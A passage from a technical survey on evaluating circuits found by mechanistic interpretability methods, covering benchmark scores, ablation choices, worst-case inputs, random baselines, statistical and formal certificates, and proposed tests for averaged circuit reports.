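CPR (integrated circuit performance ratio) and CMD (integrated circuit-model distance) are the area and distance scores from the earlier comparisons, so a high CPR and a low CMD are good. If faithfulness were 1.4 over half of the range and 0.6 over the other half, CPR would be 1.0, which is fairly good, but CMD would be 0.4.

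The benchmark also includes a model that Mueller and colleagues trained to perform the indirect object task with a circuit they chose in advance. Here the score is the probability that a random edge from the known circuit ranks above a random edge from outside it, so guessing would score about 0.5. The table compares this score with CMD on the indirect object task in two ordinary models:

| Method | Known circuit (higher is better) | CMD, GPT-2 small | CMD, Qwen-2.5 |
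|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| EAP-IG, averaging over inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| EAP-IG, averaging over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Uniform gradient sampling | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

A method can do well on one test and badly on the other. Exact patching has the best CMD in GPT-2 small but does worse than chance on the known circuit. Information flow routes, a method that compares what components write and read without intervening on the network, ties with the standard version of EAP-IG on the known circuit, but its circuits in Qwen-2.5 are hardly better than random ones. The tests used different networks, and Mueller and colleagues gave exact patching fewer examples because it is slow, so we can't tell from these results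 why the tests disagree.

Standard EAP-IG performed best on average in these first results. The competition ensembles that Arad and colleagues describe, and then Matryoshka Attribution, have since scored better than it on CPR.

#### Does the benchmark assume one right circuit?

The test with a known circuit counts every edge outside that circuit as a mistake, even if training left a second working route. If the designers of the exclusive-or network had declared the single x2 component the known circuit, a method that returned the equally perfect pair would get no credit.

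CPR and CMD rest on a weaker assumption. Two methods that return entirely different circuits can both get a perfect CMD. Methods that reach high faithfulness with few edges score better on both metrics, but this reflects a preference for short explanations and isn't evidence about how the network works. The preference has little effect on the scores, because circuits with more than 20% of the edges determine 80% of the area. The 68-edge greater-than circuit has about 0.2% of the edges, so circuits of its size hardly affect them.

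### How the test changes the verdict

Researchers can get very different scores for the same circuit. Miller and colleagues re-examined the 87% score that Wang and colleagues reported in 2022, changing one choice in the method at a time. Ablating edges instead of whole heads raised the score substantially. Patching in activations from another sentence gave lower scores than patching in averages, and ablating at every word position gave lower scores than ablating only at the positions the circuit specifies.

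Edge ablation at specific positions best matches what Wang and colleagues claimed, since they defined their circuit by edges and positions. The median score with this method was well over 100%, while other combinations gave scores below 0%. The score also depended on how many reference sentences were used for the averages. Miller and colleagues could reproduce the 87% with only about four, and using more raised the score.

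A good average can also hide poor agreement on individual prompts. The middle half of individual sentence scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few sentences scored tens of thousands of percent. Some of these extremes come from dividing by a very small logit difference, but Miller and colleagues still recommend reporting the worst cases as well as the average.

Even in networks with a known circuit, the correct answer depends on the choice of ablation. One of the compiled transformers calculates the fraction of characters so far that are "x". Its program uses one edge only to get each character's position, which is the same for every input. The circuit needs this edge if activations are replaced with zeros, which destroys the position information, but not if they are patched from another input, which preserves it. Earlier comparisons had used the zero-ablation circuit as the correct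 answer but searched by patching. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of ablation for both, all three methods they tested recovered the circuit perfectly.

They conclude that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. In the indirect-object task, replacing activations with zeros tests for a circuit that also decides to output a name, while replacing them with averages tests for one that chooses between names once that decision is made. Circuits found in these two ways are not really competing explanations, because they explain different behaviours.

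#### Worst-case inputs

uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, looked for inputs where published circuits disagree most with their networks. They combined 1,000 task prompts with 1,000 contrasting prompts and measured the KL divergence for all million pairs:

| Circuit | Mean | 99th percentile | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
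| Python documentation | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

The worst cases for the indirect object circuit often involved a kiss or a necklace. The researchers suggest that components outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts, but they did not identify any. For the Python documentation circuit, seven of the ten worst cases used the same contrasting prompt, which led the circuit to predict a parameter called "file" that was absent from the original prompt. The greater-than circuit was more robust, and its most likely answer matched the network's even in its ten worst cases.

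This test is harsher than the original ones. The contrasting sentences could differ in the object and the place as well as the names, but Wang and colleagues only claimed to explain how the network chooses between names. Some of the divergence may therefore come from information the circuit was not meant to carry.

A search like this finds bad cases but doesn't rule out worse ones. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso also derived how many samples are needed to bound a high percentile. For example, with 1,282 independent samples, the sample's 96th percentile is at least as high as the true 95th percentile with 95% confidence. The remaining 5% of inputs could still be much worse.

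#### Random subsets as rivals

In *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Rai and Ganguly (2026) studied a small transformer that recognises sprays of particles from top quarks. They selected six of its 16 attention heads. The full network ranked a random top-quark spray above a random background spray with probability 0.979, and the six heads did so with probability 0.953.

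They then tested 200 random sets of six heads. These averaged 0.869, but 8 of them scored 0.953 or more. There are 8,008 possible sets of six, so if the sample is representative, about 320 of them do at least as well as the selected circuit. Rai and Ganguly accept that their circuit's performance isn't unique. They prefer it because it performs well and has a clear interpretation, in which some heads produce a signal, others relay it and one reads it out.

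The 8 sets may not be independent mechanisms, because one head alone scores 0.868 and many of the successful sets may contain it. The comparison also measures how well each set does the task, not how closely it reproduces the network's outputs.

Random baselines reveal less in larger graphs. In GPT-2 small, random circuits needed most of the network's edges to perform comparably to published ones, yet Chen and colleagues found alternatives by searching for them. A circuit can therefore look unique in a test against random circuits because random sampling almost never finds the alternatives.

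### Certificates for one circuit

Some newer methods attach a guarantee to a circuit's score. Anani and colleagues' certificates instead guarantee that small changes to the data won't overturn a component's selection.

#### Confidence intervals

Researchers often keep checking a score as they collect results and stop when it looks good. An ordinary 95% interval will then miss the true value more than 5% of the time. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) uses intervals that remain valid however often researchers check and whenever they stop.

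The more precise version works like a series of bets. An imaginary gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets against the claim that the true average score is m. If the claim is right, the bets are fair, and the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units. The method rejects every value of m against which the gambler reaches 20 units, and the remaining values form the interval. After 2,000 tests on GPT-2 small, these intervals had a margin of about 0.005, compared with 0.070 for a simpler method that ignores how much the scores vary.

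Asiaee tested five circuits of different sizes on the indirect object task by running the model on a contrasting sentence while restoring the original activations of each circuit's heads. Recovery is the share of the lost logit difference that this brings back, clipped to between 0 and 1.

| Heads in the circuit | Tests to certify at least 0.95 | Tests to certify at least 0.90 | Estimated recovery |
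|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 840 | 110 | 0.964 |
| 7 | 1,545 | 118 | 0.959 |
| 9 | 413 | 104 | 0.970 |
| 11 | 369 | 104 | 0.971 |
| 13 | 357 | 102 | 0.972 |

All five circuits receive both certificates. The three-head circuit consists of heads that write the answer after earlier parts of the network have determined which name to choose. Restoring these heads' activations also restores the result of that earlier computation, so high recovery doesn't mean that the three heads can do the task alone. Because recovery has an upper limit, a circuit that overshoots by restoring 150% of the difference also counts as perfect.

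The result also depends on which interventions the researcher chooses. In another experiment, Asiaee compared a digit-recognition network with a simplified version that kept 256 of the 512 neurons in one layer. The two agreed 99% of the time when each retained neuron had a 10% chance of taking its value from another image, but only 69% of the time when that chance was 50%. Asiaee says the method makes the estimate of a score reliable but can't determine whether the explanation captures the right causal structure.

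#### Proofs over a region of inputs

Hadad and colleagues use proof instead of sampling to compare a circuit with the full network. For each image in a set, they define a continuous region containing all slightly altered versions of it. They join the circuit and the full network into one larger network with a shared input. A verification program then checks whether any input in the region can make the two outputs differ by more than a fixed tolerance. If it proves that none can, the guarantee covers all of the infinitely many inputs in that region.

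They compared this with ordinary greedy removal, which tests circuits on sampled inputs. The table shows how often those ordinary circuits stayed within the tolerance over the whole region:

| Image data | Ordinary circuits that held | Average components, ordinary → proved | Average time for a proved circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 46.5% | 16.5 → 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| MNIST (digits) | 19.2% | 12.6 → 15.8 | 10 minutes |
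| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 27.6% | 28.9 → 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet (aircraft taxiing) | 9.5% | 5.8 → 6.8 | 3 minutes |

All the proved circuits held, and they were only slightly larger than those found by ordinary discovery. The proofs take minutes even for small image networks, where ordinary discovery takes less than a second. Current verification programs can't handle the largest models.

A second kind of proof, covering the ablation, shows that the circuit stays close to the network no matter which input from the region supplies the patched activations. Circuits that Hadad and colleagues found by replacing activations with zeros or averages met this condition only 33% to 63% of the time.

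#### Why a certificate leaves room for rivals

A certificate shows that one circuit's score is above a threshold, or that its error is below a threshold, but gives no information about other circuits. In the exclusive-or network, both circuits match the network on every possible input, so a verifier would certify both with a tolerance of zero. More data or a better verifier would not distinguish them. An exhaustive search of small networks likewise left many perfect circuits.

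A stricter ablation lets each removed component take its value from a different input. The two copies of x1 then no longer have to cancel, so both small circuits fail. To pass, a circuit must contain all five components whose output varies, and it can leave out only the sixth, which always outputs 0. The answer is now nearly unique, but it includes almost the whole network, and the test relies on combinations of activations that no single input produces.

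Hadad and colleagues also show how to prove statements about all valid circuits, if adding components never makes a circuit fail. They look for blocking sets, which are groups of components whose removal breaks every circuit. Every valid circuit contains at least one component from each blocking set, and the smallest set of components that meets this condition is a smallest valid circuit.

In the example with A, B and C, the smallest blocking sets are {C} and {A, B}, so every valid circuit needs C and at least one of A and B. This is more informative than a certificate of minimum size for either {A, C} or {B, C}, because those two circuits tie for smallest.

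### How to test an average

A weighted report needs its own tests. The competition's ensembles don't provide one, because their averaged scores were submitted to the benchmark as a single ranking of edges. The following tests are proposals that build on the methods above.

#### Predicting held-out ablations

An analyst could set aside some random groups of components before calculating any weights, then ablate each group K in the full network and measure F(M without K). A single circuit C predicts F(C without K). The average predicts

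the sum over circuits C of w(C) · F(C without K),

where w(C) is the weight of circuit C. The report with the smaller squared error predicts the network better. This turns completeness into a contest between reports. Han and colleagues made a similar check on gene networks when they compared inclusion probabilities with held-out data.

The average would not always be the better predictor, since in the example with A, B and C it greatly overestimates the effect of removing A. The analyst could do better with the same list by predicting that the behaviour will survive whenever at least one good circuit is intact, which is right for every possible ablation in this example.

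That rule fails in the exclusive-or network. Removing the x2 component leaves the working pair intact, but the network then outputs 0 for every input. Chen and colleagues saw something similar in GPT-2 small, where removing one sheaf left most of the other's edges in place but reduced accuracy to chance. Held-out ablations could therefore show whether the network can still use one listed circuit when another is removed, or whether the circuits work only in isolation.

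#### Checking the probabilities

Inclusion probabilities are calibrated if they match observed frequencies. Across many networks with known circuits, about 70% of the edges with a probability near 0.7 should belong to the known circuit. If only 80 of 200 such edges do, these probabilities are too high. The benchmark's score for known circuits can't detect this because it depends only on how the edges are ranked, so dividing every probability by ten would leave the score unchanged.

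The analyst first has to decide what an inclusion probability means. In the example, A and B each have an inclusion probability of 0.58, although the network contains and uses both. These probabilities would be too low when tested against a known circuit that includes both. But they may still be correct as the total weight of the good circuits that contain each component.

For that second meaning, an analyst can compute exact answers if the network is small. The particle classifier has 16 heads, so the analyst could test all 65,536 subsets of them, calculate each subset's weight exactly, and compare the resulting inclusion probabilities with estimates from a Markov chain or repeated discovery runs. This would check the estimates, but the exact probabilities would still depend on the chosen temperature and size penalty.

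#### Comparing reports at equal cost

Researchers should compare an average of 100 discovery runs with the best circuit that a single method can find using the same amount of computation. Otherwise, the average may do better only because it used more computation. The single-circuit method could use the extra computation to process more data, search for longer or make several attempts, with separate data to choose among them.

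In Mondorf and colleagues' competition results for the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, Edge Pruning initialised with EAP-IG's scores did nearly as well alone as the four-method ensemble that included it. Most of the ensemble's gain over EAP-IG therefore came from a better method that takes more compute, rather than from averaging. Averaging contributed more in Qwen-2.5, where Edge Pruning with the same initialisation did no better alone than EAP-IG.

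Researchers should test both reports on the same inputs and ablations, because the difference between their scores then usually varies less than two separate scores would. Asiaee's intervals apply directly to this difference. In one comparison of two simplified digit-recognition networks, the estimated difference was 3.3 percentage points. The simpler interval's margin of 6.7 points was too wide to show which network was better, but the betting interval's margin of 1.6 points was narrow enough.
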